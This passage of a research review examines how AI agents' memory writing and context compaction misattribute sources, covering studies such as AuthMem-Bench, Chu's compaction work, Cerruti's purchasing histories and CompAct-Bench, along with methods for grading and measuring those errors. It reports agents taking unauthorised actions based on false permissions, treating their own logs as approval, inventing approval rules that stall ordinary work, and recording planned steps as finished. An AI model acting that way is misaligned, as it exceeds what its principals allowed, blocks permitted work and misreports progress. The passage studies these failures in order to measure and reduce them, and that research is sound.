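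Comparisons between models also change when only retained claims are counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 upgraded similar shares of all claims, 20.2 and 20.7 percent, but 85 and 56 percent of the claims they retained. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score with one of the Mem0 prompts, but only because it retained none of the 350 claims.

The conditional rate also has a weakness, because each model is scored only on the claims it chose to store. Forced retention largely removes this problem, since every model then stored between 79 and 85 percent of the claims. With forced retention, GPT-5.5 upgraded 53 percent of the claims it stored, and Qwen3.7-Max upgraded 74 percent.

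Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability is in the underlying model. Their results for GPT-5.4 mini support this, since the instruction to keep the source lowered its conditional rate only from 69 to 37 percent. But the same instruction lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 66 percent to under 1 percent, so that model could evidently keep the source but had not done so without the instruction.

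The judge's labels seem reliable enough for these comparisons. A second model agreed with 85 percent of them in a sample weighted toward hard cases, and a majority vote with a third model changed the overall upgrade rate by only 0.2 points.

A more serious limitation is that the writing test measures attribution errors in only one direction. When the user had stated the claim, the judge checked whether it reached memory, but not whether the memory attributed it to the user. A writer that put "a third party reports" in front of every claim would have no upgrades and could still have perfect retention. Without the opposite error rate, nobody can calculate a *d*′ for the writers or tell whether an instruction improved their discrimination or just made them attribute less to the user.

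### What readers do with a source they can see

The reading test does have both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Zhan and colleagues gave each of the seven models a prepared memory and a request that could not be completed without that memory, for instance because the request left out the user's city. Acting on the claim in memory counts as a hit if the user had stated it and a false alarm if not.

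| Memory given to the reader | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source removed | 49.4% | 50.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Source removed, general warning added | 26.1% | 26.2% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Source in the prose | 53.6% | 40.5% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Source removed, label added | 53.9% | 5.8% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Source in the prose and in a label | 53.9% | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Without a source, the two memories in a pair are identical, so *d*′ must be near 0. The third row shows a reading failure, because the readers acted on the claim 40.5 percent of the time even though the memory correctly attributed it to someone other than the user. A general warning that memory might be unreliable made the readers more cautious about every claim, regardless of its true source, which changed their bias but left their sensitivity at 0. Labels that gave each memory's authority worked much better, even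 when the prose contained no source.

These values of *d*′ are approximate because they come from rates pooled over seven models and many kinds of task, and a *d*′ from pooled rates is not the average of the individual values. With the source in both prose and label, the pooled *d*′ is 2.0, but it is about 2.6 for GPT-5.5 and about 1.2 for GPT-5.4 mini.

The scoring also distorts the results, because a reader gets a hit only if it calls the right tool with exactly the right arguments. The hit rate never rises above 54 percent. Suppose the readers could complete only 60 percent of the tasks, regardless of who had stated the claim. Among those tasks, the hit and false-alarm rates for sources in the prose would be 89 and 68 percent, and *d*′ would be 0.8 instead of 0.3. The order of the conditions would probably stay the same, but the size of the gaps depends on how the tester treats failures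 unrelated to source.

The prompt that defined the labels also set a policy for using them. For example, readers could not use an "unendorsed" memory to settle a protected detail without the user's confirmation. Readers that saw only "a third-party report says" had no such rule, so some of them may have known who made the claim and judged it good enough to use. To find out whether these readers missed the source or only lacked the rule, a tester could give the policy to readers that have the source only in the prose, and ask every reader who stated the claim.

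Zhan and colleagues also ran writing and reading together, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. The reader acted on 139 of the 350 claims that users had stated and on 59 of the 350 third-party claims. Those rates give a *d*′ of 0.7, which suggests moderate discrimination. But much of this apparent discrimination came from the writer leaving third-party claims out of memory. It stored 256 of the users' claims and only 139 of the third-party ones. Among the stored claims, the reader acted on 54 percent of the users' and 42 percent of the third-party ones, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.3.

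When Qwen3.7-Max labelled each stored memory by looking up its origin in the full history, unauthorised actions fell from 59 to 0 and authorised ones stayed at 140. Its labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 percent of 4,453 memories. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, because 80 percent of the memories came from users. Only 19 came from the assistant, and it labelled 13 of those correctly, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can identify an agent's own conclusions.

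### Restated permissions and the agent's own log

Cerruti and colleagues (September 2026) traced some false permissions to repetition. They generated purchasing histories in which an approver replaced a permission with a narrower one. The histories differed only in how often someone without authority later restated the old version. With no restatements, the written records wrongly permitted 0.5 percent of unauthorised requests. The rate was 17.5 percent with two restatements and 13.4 percent with four.

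In effect, the writers treated a colleague's outdated remark as a new decision by the approver. The remark was familiar and had once been correct, and only its source showed that it should change nothing. Similarly, people who repeatedly imagine an act become more likely to remember performing it. However, the writers' error rate did not keep rising with more repetitions, so whether the remark was restated seems to matter more than how often.

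The writers also misread the agent's own actions. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history recording what the reader had done, and had the writer update its record. The writers created 171 permissions that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. For example, they treated an order the agent had placed as evidence that it was allowed to place such orders. This error confuses what the agent did with what it was told, and a long-running agent that compacts its memory repeatedly would have many chances to make it.

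Repeated updating was a large part of the problem. When the permissions were stored as structured records, readers took 27.7 percent of unauthorised actions if the writer had updated its record message by message, and 0.8 percent if the writer had written it once from the full history. Periodically rebuilding the record from the history helped, but the benefit could be short-lived. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent after a rebuild that followed the last misleading remarks, but 48.1 percent if two ordinary updates came after that rebuild.

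### Permissions and rules that nobody gave

Of these studies, *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) is the closest to ordinary compaction. An agent works on a task with tools and writes a summary for itself, and a new copy continues from the summary without seeing the original request. A ledger records which actions the agent may take, so the summary can be checked against it. The main held-out tests, on tasks that played no part in developing the method, used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

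False permissions and false restrictions were both uncommon. In one set, two AI readers checked every summary that a rule-based program had flagged. They confirmed permissions that the record did not support in 0.1 percent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3 percent of gpt-oss-20b's, and unsupported restrictions, such as a claim that an ordinary step needs approval, in 1.2 and 2.4 percent. These figures are probably too low, because nobody read the unflagged summaries, and when Chu checked 60 items by hand, 12 that the AI readers had not confirmed also seemed to be errors.

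Chu used replay to test whether such sentences matter, restarting the new copy several times from the same saved state while changing only its text. One condition replaced the unsupported sentences with neutral filler, and another replaced them with the true permission. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation after a summary with an unsupported restriction.

| Tasks | Original summary | Neutral filler | True permission | Full history |
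|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 98% | 59% | 2% | 70% |
| Held-out tasks, planned test | 85% | 80% | 29% | 34% |
| Held-out tasks, follow-up | 78% | 68% | 17% | 35% |

The large effect on the development tasks did not carry over to other tasks. The test Chu specified in advance found no significant difference between the original sentences and the filler (*p* = 0.58). The follow-up, which came after that result, did find one (*p* = 0.027), but it came mostly from Qwen3-8B and disappeared when either of two task groups was left out. Another planned check was not significant either (*p* = 0.11). The evidence that the false sentences themselves caused the requests is therefore weak outside the development tasks.

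The last two columns suggest why. In many held-out tasks, the agent had asked for approval to publish to the wrong place, the system had rejected the request, and the summary then stated that publishing needed approval. With that sentence removed, the new copy still didn't know where it was allowed to publish, so it still had a reason to ask. Stating the true permission supplied the name of the place. The failure still occurred in writing the summary, but the missing name may have done more harm than the false rule. A tester who only deletes false sentences would miss this effect, which is a reason to include an ideal summary as well.

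False permissions were rarer, but removing them had a clearer effect. In two sets that Chu pooled after seeing the results, replacing the false approval with filler reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. There were none with the full history. In a later set, the same replacement reduced them from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. Of the 42 held-out summaries with a false approval, 21 followed a remark by someone who could not approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". Another 18 followed the withdrawal of a real approval, which the summary usually left out. About half of these errors look like mistakes about who had said something, and most of the others look like forgetting.

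Many of the unsupported restrictions seem to have started before compaction. In 46 of the 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often as a guess such as "I might need approval". A model that copied this guess into its summary as a rule would confuse an inferred event with a reported one. Copying can explain at most 17 of the 46 cases, because the other 29 came from Qwen3 models, whose software removes earlier reasoning before the model writes its summary. Those models may have made the same guess again.

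A change to the standing instructions fits that explanation. The original prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. In two tests planned in advance, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent on the development tasks and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on held-out tasks. The agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. A better compactor or a more careful reader would not have addressed this cause, so a tester who finds a false rule in a summary should also look for it in the log before the cut-off.

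### Permission is only part of source

All three studies measure what an agent may do more directly than where its information came from, and the two can differ. After Cerruti and colleagues deleted every record that cited a source without authority, the remaining records still permitted 5.4 percent of unauthorised requests, because a record can name the right approver but get the amount or expiry date wrong. A reader can also correctly remember that a claim came from a web page and still make the mistake of using it.

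None of the three scores all four event classes, and none would reliably catch the migration error. AuthMem-Bench gives an agent's finished step and its intention the same label. Chu's readers were instructed not to count a report of a completed action unless it also claimed permission. The records in Cerruti and colleagues' benchmark contain only permissions. To find out whether a plan is wrongly recorded as a completed act or wrongly read as one, a researcher would have to test matched logs for all four classes with written summaries, ideal summaries and the full history.

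### Marking uncertain claims or leaving them out

A developer who wants fewer false claims in summaries can tell the writer to mark uncertain claims or to omit them. No study here compares the two instructions directly, but the prompts in AuthMem-Bench differ in roughly this way. The table covers four of those prompts, with counts pooled over the seven models. Every column except the last is about claims the user did not make.

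| Prompt | Instruction about source | Retained | Upgraded, of all | Upgraded, of retained | User's own claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 classic | use only user and assistant messages | 8% | 8% | 95% | 60% |
| Mem0-inspired | add no information about origin | 17% | 16% | 96% | 56% |
| LangMem | caveat uncertain or reported information | 34% | 16% | 47% | 62% |
| Mem0 additive | distinguish the user's statements from the assistant's | 34% | 17% | 50% | 72% |

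Mem0 classic's prompt comes closest to an instruction to omit third-party claims, since most of them arrived in tool results. It had the fewest upgrades overall, but it dropped almost all third-party claims, and nearly all that remained had lost their source. With LangMem's instruction to mark claims, the conditional rate was half that of the Mem0-inspired prompt, although both had a rate of 16 percent across all claims. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the instructions about source may not explain all of these differences.

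Whether marking sources is safer depends on the reader. For a rough estimate, suppose that readers act on 50.3 percent of claims without a source and 40.5 percent of claims with a source in the prose, as they did with the prepared memories. Out of 100 claims that the user did not make, LangMem's prompt would then lead to about 15 unauthorised actions and the Mem0-inspired prompt to about 9. LangMem's prompt would do more harm even though it preserves more sources, because it also stores twice as many claims and readers often ignore sources given in the prose. If the writer stored nearly every claim with its source, as in the forced condition, the estimate would be 34. Correct labels on those same memories would reduce it to about 3.

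Marking therefore works best when the mark is a separate field and the reader has instructions to respect it. The memory system MemIR could fill in that field from its pointers to the original passages, without relying on the writer's choice of words. If a developer cannot control the reader, it is safer to omit claims that the agent can do without.

Omission can also make results worse. Cerruti and colleagues told writers to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. Unauthorised actions fell from 26.6 to 8.5 percent in procurement and from 45.9 to 11.8 percent in finance, with no loss of legitimate actions. In cybersecurity, however, unauthorised actions rose from 10.5 to 20.4 percent, and legitimate actions fell from 88.4 to 78.7 percent. With the instruction, the writers produced more updates that the memory software rejected as malformed. When a rejected update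 was meant to withdraw a permission, that permission stayed in force.

Chu tried a compaction prompt with a heading for approvals and an instruction to include only facts the model had seen. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 5.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.7 percent of gpt-oss-20b's, compared with roughly 7.4 and 3.9 percent with the default prompt. A prompt for just a brief note, with no rule about facts, did about as well, at 4.3 and 2.2 percent. With around 230 summaries for each model and prompt, these differences are too small to show that the rule helped.

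The right instruction also depends on the event class. Losing a plan is more harmful than losing a guess, because an agent can often make the guess again or check the facts. If the writer omits everything the log does not confirm, the live migration disappears from the summary along with the guesses, and the next agent may deploy without it.

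## Whether source errors change what the agent does next

A probe shows which class an agent assigns to an event when asked, but not whether the agent would have acted on that answer. An agent that remembers a planned migration as finished may still check the database before it deploys and see that the column is missing. Asking can also make the agent more careful and so hide an error that would have led it to skip a step. Testers can avoid both problems by observing what the agent does without asking it about the event.

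### Three behavioural signs

A source error matters most when the agent skips a step it had only planned, repeats a step it had finished, or relies on a guess as if it were established. Each of these behaviors corresponds to a cell in the table that compares the agent's answers with the true classes.

| Sign | What the agent does after compaction | Matching source error | Forgetting that looks the same |
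|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | takes a step that depends on the planned one, or reports the planned one as done, without performing it | planned event called "performed" | planned event that "did not come up" |
| Repeated step | performs the step again although nothing has changed to justify it | performed event called "planned" | performed event that "did not come up" |
| Building on a guess | relies on an unchecked conclusion as if something had confirmed it | inferred event called "reported" | none |

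The first two signs can result from either forgetting or a source error, as the last column shows. The third rules out forgetting, because an agent cannot build on a guess it has forgotten. It does not prove a source error, though, since the agent may remember that something was a guess and take the risk anyway.

A tester also has to decide what counts as a repeat, because an agent that reruns its tests after an edit is right to do so. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a program that counted a call as a repeat if it was identical to an earlier one, and also counted calls that returned an error. At 590 compactions, they restored the same saved state and let the agent take up to five actions, either from the summary or with its recent history intact. With the summary, the agent's first action was 10.8 percentage points more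 likely to return an error and 3.1 points more likely to be a repeat.

This rule counts cases where an agent reopens a file to recover its contents, which is usually a sign of forgetting. It also misses skipped steps, because they leave no call to count. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss "silent state corruption", which would include a migration that the agent wrongly treats as done.

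### One coding session, restarted many times

In November 2026 Woolford and Suzuki published a behavioural test based on the coding session in which summaries wrongly stated that no extension could change how Pi copies text. The user wanted copied text to paste without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent had worked out in its reasoning that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and had decided to build one. Its first compaction came before it had written any of that code. Afterwards it built a workaround and told the user that it could not change the copy function.

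Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before that compaction and restarted it many times. They counted a run as keeping its direction if the code it had committed by the end of its turn, or after 90 minutes, intercepted Pi's own copying. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without being told which compactor the run had used.

| Model | Compaction | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|---|
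| Qwen3.8-27B | none | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without its guidance text | 20 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |

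The agent kept its direction in every run without compaction, so its ordinary variability is unlikely to explain the losses in the other rows. TC, the mechanical compactor that keeps the agent's prose word for word, did about twice as well as either alternative (one-sided *p* = 0.003 against pi-vcc and 0.005 against Pi's summary).

A test of retention would have missed this difference, because none of the three compactors kept the reasoning in which the agent stated its decision. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that TC did better because it kept the words and tool calls that followed from the decision. In one of the sentences that followed, the agent said it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface. With the version of TC that had no access to reasoning, 21 of the 28 runs that quoted or paraphrased this sentence kept their direction, compared with 19 of the other 42.

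### Agents that adopted the summariser's verdict

In 31 of the 35 runs that continued from Pi's default summary, the agent showed it knew its information was second-hand, by mentioning compaction or by referring to the summary or its earlier work as something reported to it. Yet several agents treated the summariser's verdict on the copy function as their own finding. One wrote that the extension had no access to the interface and added "Confirmed." Another said it remembered the verdict from the summary, then reasoned from it as settled. Twelve agents checked a claim in the summary, but it was almost always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

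These agents were relying on a guess, since the summariser had inferred the verdict itself and contradicted what the agents had worked out. It is less clear that this changed what they built. The summariser stated flatly in 26 of the 35 summaries that the copy function was out of reach, but Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between a summary's verdict and the run's outcome. Several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen log entries.

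In 8 of the 11 TC runs that lost their direction, the agent settled on the same false belief, that no extension could intercept the copying. TC uses no model to write its text, and the agents reached this belief after the compaction, often by rereading Pi's code. With Pi's default summary, agents settled on it in 14 of the 22 runs that lost their direction. Some of those 14 might have done so whatever their summary contained.

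The case that a source error did harm is stronger with GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its summaries presented the session as a finished investigation, 16 concluded that Pi had no supported way to intercept the copying, and all 20 runs lost their direction. But because no run kept its direction, nobody can compare outcomes across summaries. A tester could replace only the false conclusion and restart the runs, as Chu did with false permissions.

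There is only weak evidence that TC's guidance text, a notice to the agent about the compacted record, made a difference. The agent kept its direction in 24 of 35 runs with the text and 20 of 35 without it. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18), but a test this small could have detected only a large effect.

The guidance seemed to change what agents looked for. With it, 8 of 37 searches of the old record were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it. Six of those eight searches returned the original plan. Five of the agents that received it adopted it at once, and all five kept their direction.

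The study covers only one decision in one session, which Woolford and Suzuki chose because the original agent had gone wrong there. The small *p*-values show that TC did better at that point, but they don't show that it would do better in other sessions. Woolford also designed TC, but biased scoring is unlikely because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and three of four other models that rescored the code reproduced every registered result. These precautions don't rule out the possibility that this session happened to suit TC's design.

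### Twelve compactors on 200 tasks

Chen and colleagues' CompAct-Bench, also published in November 2026, covers many more tasks: 79 in web search, 96 in programming and 25 in office-style work with files and tools. An agent had solved each task in all three of its runs. The researchers took one of these runs per task, stopped it after 25, 50 or 75 percent of its actions, and had each of twelve models compact the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the compacted text.

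On average the agent completed 56.7 percent of the tasks, from 46.0 percent with Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro as the compactor to 68.5 percent with Claude Opus 5. The 43.3 percent failure rate probably overestimates the damage from compaction, because each continuation could take only as many actions as the original run had left. The three screening runs did not have this limit. Even with the full history, a fresh attempt might have needed a few more actions than the limit allowed. More than 90 percent of the failures in each kind of task came from running out of actions.

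To study the failures, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, which was also one of the compactors, list what an agent would need to know to continue each task. The lists averaged 27.9 items. Overall, 38.4 percent of the items were facts, 20.7 percent were constraints and goals, 24.4 percent were execution progress (which actions were complete or pending), and 16.5 percent were epistemic status (whether a claim was confirmed, rejected, hypothetical or unresolved). Progress corresponds roughly to the difference between performed and planned events. Epistemic status resembles the difference between reported and inferred events, but it records how settled a claim is rather than who made it.

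GPT-5.6-Sol then compared each compacted text with the list, without seeing what the agent did next. The compactors preserved 69.1 percent of the items, omitted 25.3 percent and distorted 5.6 percent. This table gives the share of failed continuations whose compacted text contained each type of error. An early failure is one that ended before the agent ran out of actions, usually with a wrong answer.

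| Error in the compacted text | Early failures | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative evidence stated as a conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Completed or pending work recorded wrongly | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Important fact missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Statement that contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Goal or restriction changed or lost | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Settled question dropped or reopened | 0.0% | 3.6% |

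The table's first two rows show the errors closest to source confusion, and both are more common in early failures. That pattern makes sense, because an agent that mistakes a guess for a finding has less reason to keep looking. But chance could explain the 10.7-point difference in the first row. The published percentages fit a total of only 67 early failures, which would give that difference a standard error of about 6 points. The table also leaves out successful continuations, so it does not show whether these errors were more common when the agent failed than when it succeeded.

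In a separate step, GPT-5.6-Sol read what the agent did after compaction, without seeing the compacted text, using a list of behaviours that included all three signs. Agents repeated completed work in 54.8 percent of failed continuations, acted on an unverified idea in 45.9 percent and skipped unfinished work in 9.8 percent. The next table shows how much more or less common each sign was, in percentage points, when the compacted text contained a given error.

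| Error in the compacted text | Repeated work | Skipped work | Acted on an unverified idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important fact missing | +18.2 | +2.2 | −2.6 |
| Completed or pending work recorded wrongly | +13.8 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| Tentative evidence stated as a conclusion | −2.0 | +4.2 | +5.2 |

Repeated work is most strongly associated with missing facts, so in these tasks it looks more like a sign of forgetting than of source confusion. Building on a guess is more common when the error that should lead to it is present, but only by 5.2 points. The migration error would appear as skipped work, the rarest of the three behaviours. These tasks may offer few chances to make that error, since most of them reward an agent for finding an answer or fixing a bug.

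### When the status of a claim changes

Two of the search tasks show how a claim's status can affect what the agent does even when the facts survive compaction. In one, the agent had to find a school with a Latin name, formed by the merger of a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut-off it found Emmanuel College, which fitted the merger, but Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. In the original run the agent did not accept Emmanuel College and kept searching for 31 more actions. One compactor put the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from that text submitted the wrong answer after two actions.

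The other task was to find a medical article with seven authors. The agent had found one that matched the rarest clue, saw that it had eight authors, and moved on. All twelve compacted texts mentioned that it had eight authors. Three recorded the article as rejected, one only listed the mismatch, and eight left it open as a candidate. The agent found the right article when it started from any of the first four texts. When it started from the eight that left the candidate open, it used up all 39 actions in five cases.

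A four-class source score could miss the second failure. The judgement about the article comes from the agent, so it is classed as inferred whether the text presents the article as rejected or still possible. A tester of search agents should therefore also record whether each conclusion was settled at the cut-off, much as the outcome field separates failed attempts from completed ones.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

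An agent can behave correctly without remembering anything, because its files may show what it has done. To measure this, Chen and colleagues restarted some tasks with only the original instructions, without a history or summary. For programming tasks, they compared the original files with the files as they stood at the cut-off. The table shows the share of tasks completed, and the rows with compacted text are averages over the twelve compactors.

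| Tasks and what the agent had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, original files only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Programming, files at the cut-off | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming, files at the cut-off and compacted text | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search, nothing | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, compacted text | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

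When an agent with no memory of a programming run took over three quarters of the way through, it completed 71.9 percent of the tasks using only the files. A compactor might therefore lose the source of every event and still score fairly well on programming tasks. In search tasks, the agent's findings exist only in its context, so it depends much more on the compacted text.

Giving the agent access to more of its history does not necessarily change the score either. Salle and colleagues tested three models with a compactor that also saved the full history to a file and gave the agent the file's location. None did measurably better with the file than with the summary alone.

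An agent may also recover from an error but take longer to finish. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted agents at each of 197 compactions, nine times with the summary and nine times with the text it had replaced. The summary made the rest of the run longer on average in 151 cases, but it lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in only 11. Many of the agents apparently took extra steps to recover the lost information.

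This also makes it hard to infer the effect of compaction from a run's outcome. Of 67 compactions in runs that had failed, 43 made no difference to the success rate. Of 130 in runs that had succeeded, 27 lowered it, though with nine restarts per condition, some of the smaller changes will be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that some failures after compaction have other causes, such as a change in the code, a tool call that took too long, or the agent overlooking evidence it still had.

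An agent that queries the database before it deploys may have lost track of the migration, or it may remember the plan and be checking as a precaution. TC's guidance text includes an instruction to check, so a tester who counted every check as a sign of confusion would penalise TC for working as intended.

### Probes in one copy, free work in another

Probes and behaviour have different weaknesses, so a tester can use both on the same compacted text. The tester saves that text together with the files, databases and other systems the agent was using. Some copies of the agent each answer one probe with their tools off. Other copies continue the task with their tools on, without seeing any probes. A third group continues the task from the full history, which shows how often the agent makes the same mistakes without compaction.

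*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) also calls for recall probes after compaction, partly because a score for the finished task combines the effects of everything the compactor lost. The paired design adds the match between each answer and what the agent did about the same event. These hypothetical results cover 60 planned steps that came due after compaction:

| Answer to the probe | Steps | Skipped by the copy that kept working |
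|---|---|---|
| "Performed" | 20 | 12 |
| "Planned" | 30 | 3 |
| "Did not come up" | 10 | 7 |

Suppose the copies with the full history skipped 4 of the 60 steps. A tester who watched only behaviour would see 22 skipped steps instead of 4, but would not know that the agent had forgotten 7 of those 22. A tester who used only probes would count 20 source errors, but would not know that 8 of them did no harm, perhaps because the agent looked at the files. At the full-history rate, the agent would skip about two of the 30 steps for which it answered correctly, so the three it did skip are weak evidence that the question prompted extra care.

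These figures would not prove that the source errors caused the skips. A confusing passage in the summary might separately cause both the wrong answer and the skipped step. To test this, the tester can correct the source of one event in the compacted text, leave everything else unchanged, and let new copies of the agent continue from there. If they skip the step much less often, the error caused the difference.

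For this test, the matched logs described earlier need a later step that depends on each inserted event. Otherwise the agent's behaviour will never reflect how it remembers the event. The events originally had to be incidental so that no later entry would reveal their class. The tester can add the dependent step without revealing the class by having it come due only after the compaction.

The saved files also have to match the log, so the agent can sometimes tell from them whether it did a step. If the agent wrote a test in one log and only planned it in another, the test file will exist in the first case but not the second. The tester should include some steps that leave nothing the agent can inspect, such as phoning a customer through a voice tool that keeps no record. If the agent wrongly skips or repeats these steps more often than steps with visible results, the difference estimates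 how much it uses its files to make up for errors in its memory. The copies should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a repeated phone call or price rise doesn't reach anyone.

How long each copy has to run depends on the error. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, measured how soon an agent visibly departed from its original course after a faulty summary. In search tasks, 97 percent of these departures appeared at the first step. In programming tasks, 60 percent appeared at the first step, 88 percent by the third and 96 percent by the sixth. About 90 percent of the failures in their workloads involved missing information, so the figures are weaker evidence about source errors. A false belief that the migration is done may have no effect until the agent is ready to deploy, so the tester should let each copy run until it reaches the step where the error would matter.

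## Grading the answers and estimating the uncertainty

A source score can be wrong because the grader misread the agent's answers, or because the test happened to use unusual runs. Adding more probes to the same runs does little to reduce either error, so the tester has to measure both.

### Rules, people and judge models

Probes with fixed options are easy to grade because a program can compare the agent's choice with the label. The tester only has to decide in advance how to score answers that pick two options or none. The tester should count these separately, since counting them as wrong would mix formatting failures with source errors.

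A person or a judge model has to grade free text, such as the handover note, by deciding whether it presents each event as performed, reported, inferred or planned. The grader should not know the correct label or which compactor the agent used. As a further safeguard, Chen and colleagues required their judge model to quote the source text for every error it found, and a program rejected any quote that did not appear in the source. This catches invented quotes, but not misreadings of real ones.

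Suppose an agent's notes mention 100 planned and 100 performed events. A judge misses one in ten of the markers that show a plan, such as "will" or "next", and reads those events as performed. It makes no other mistakes.

| | What the notes state | What the judge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned events described as planned | 80 | 72 |
| Planned events described as performed | 20 | 28 |
| Performed events described as performed | 90 | 91 |
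| Performed events described as planned | 10 | 9 |
| *d*′ | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| *c* | −0.22 | −0.38 |

The judge's mistakes raise the measured rate of the migration error from 20 to 28 percent. Because they all go in the same direction, they also make the agent look more biased towards "performed" than it is.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978:

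true share = (observed share + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of "planned" descriptions that the judge labels as planned, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of other descriptions that it does not label as planned. In the example, the formula gives (0.72 + 1 − 1) / (1 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.80, the true share.

The tester has to estimate the two rates from answers that a person has also graded, and a small sample makes those estimates very uncertain. If the judge missed 5 of 50 hand-checked plans, the 95 percent interval for *q*<sub>1</sub> would run from 79 to 96 percent. The corrected share could be anywhere from about 75 to 92 percent, before allowing for random variation in the test itself.

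Each compactor also needs its own hand-checked sample, because the judge's error rate can differ between compactors. Suppose two compactors both produce notes that mark 80 of 100 plans correctly, but the second one's notes are terser. If the judge misses one correct marker in ten in the first set of notes and two in ten in the second, it would count 72 plans for the first compactor and 64 for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model it grades. It adds that even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two scores are close.

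### How well models label attribution and uncertainty

*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested how well seven models identify who in a text treats an event as real. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the company presents the phase-out as true, but the writer does not commit to it. The paper scores models with F1, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The best F1 was 78.9 percent for the writer's own view and 25.3 percent for the views of sources the writer mentions.

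The researchers sorted the errors the best system made about those other sources. In 123 cases it named the wrong source, often the writer. In 53 it assigned the wrong degree of certainty, typically treating a future or uncommitted event as true or probable. For example, "Mary offered to buy an apple" does not establish that she bought one. A judge that made this mistake with a handover note would count plans as finished work.

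These scores probably understate what a judge can do now. A label counted as correct only if the event, source and certainty all matched, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The types of error those models made are still worth checking for.

*MetaFaith* (2025) compared models' ratings of how decisive 800 texts sound with people's ratings of the same texts. Agreement varied with the judge model and prompt, so a tester should validate the exact combination they will use. Chen and colleagues reviewed some of their judge's labels by hand but published no agreement figures, so readers cannot correct the judge's counts of guesses that became conclusions for labeling errors.

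### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two graders will agree on many events by chance if they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

The observed agreement is *p*<sub>o</sub>, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but at its usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

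As a worked example, the table compares Qwen3.7-Max's source labels for Zhan and colleagues' stored memories with the reference labels, which came from GPT-5.6-Luna.

| GPT-5.6-Luna's label | Qwen3.7-Max: user | Qwen3.7-Max: assistant | Qwen3.7-Max: tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3,527 | 1 | 27 |
| Assistant | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Tool | 22 | 0 | 857 |

The models agreed on 4,397 of the 4,453 memories, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is .987. Each chose "user" about 80 percent of the time, so they would both choose it by chance for .637 of the memories. Chance agreement on "tool" adds .039 and on "assistant" almost nothing, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is .676. Kappa is therefore (.987 − .676) / (1 − .676), or .96.

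Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is nearly as insensitive to errors on a rare class as raw agreement is. Qwen3.7-Max matched only 68 percent of the assistant labels, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 85. In an agent's log, plans may be the rare class. If they make up 2 percent of events, a grader could misread every plan and still agree with a perfect grader on 98 percent of events.

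A tester should report agreement for each class. One measure is twice the number of events that both graders put in the class, divided by the total number of times they used that label. For "assistant" this is 26/33, or .79. If a class has too few events for a useful figure, the tester should have people grade more events from that class.

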